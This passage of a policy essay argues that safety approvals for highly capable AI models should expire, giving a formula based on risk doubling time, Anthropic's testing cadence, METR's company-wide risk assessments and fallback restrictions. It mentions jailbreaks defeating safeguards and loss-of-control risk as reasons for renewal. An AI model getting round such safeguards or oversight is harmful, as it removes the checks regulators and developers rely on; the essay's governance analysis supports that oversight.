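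A sensible period depends on how close the risk is to the limit. Let R₀ be the residual risk at approval, L the highest acceptable risk, h the time in which the risk doubles, and r the time needed to retest and repair the safeguards. The approval should then last no longer than:

**h × log₂(L/R₀) − r**

Suppose, as an invented example, that the limit is two successful attacks a year, the risk doubles every 12 months, and retesting and repair take three months. If the risk at approval is one attack a year, it reaches the limit after 12 months, so the approval should last nine months to leave time for retesting and repair. If the risk starts at 1.5 attacks a year, it reaches the limit after about five months, so the approval should last only about two months. A developer that wants longer approvals therefore has a reason to make its safeguards stronger at the start.

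The doubling time is hard to know. If it might be six months, the first approval should last three months, not nine. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on loss-of-control risk even for a period of months, which supports short approval periods for the most capable models.

But short renewal periods can lead to rushed work. Anthropic's first policy required new capability tests every three months, and one round was three days late. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval to six months, explaining that teams had been rushing to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. If staff met a deadline by repeating an old test, it would add little protection, and people would soon treat renewal as a formality.

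Assessing a whole company at once might reduce the workload. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a company much more promising for misalignment than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. It tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the risk from AI agents inside the four companies from 16 February to 16 March. The explicit dates make it hard to mistake the assessment for a judgement about the following year.

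Cutting off a model on its expiry date could also harm people who depend on it, such as security staff responding to an attack. The developer could instead switch to stricter filters, or send risky requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. These restrictions would make the deadline more believable, because a regulator would be more willing to enforce them than a shutdown.

The case for giving approvals an expiry date is good for closed models that have reached a dangerous level of capability, provided that renewal requires new attacks on the safeguards and someone outside the product team decides. The case is much weaker for low-risk systems, where the cost of repeated testing could exceed the harm it prevents. Approvals that expire still need emergency triggers. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak ten days into a nine-month approval, the developer has to reopen the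 decision that day.

For open-weight models, an expiry date can stop the developer from distributing more copies, but it doesn't affect copies already downloaded. The developer has to decide before release whether the risk would be acceptable for as long as anyone might use the model, including after its safeguards have failed.
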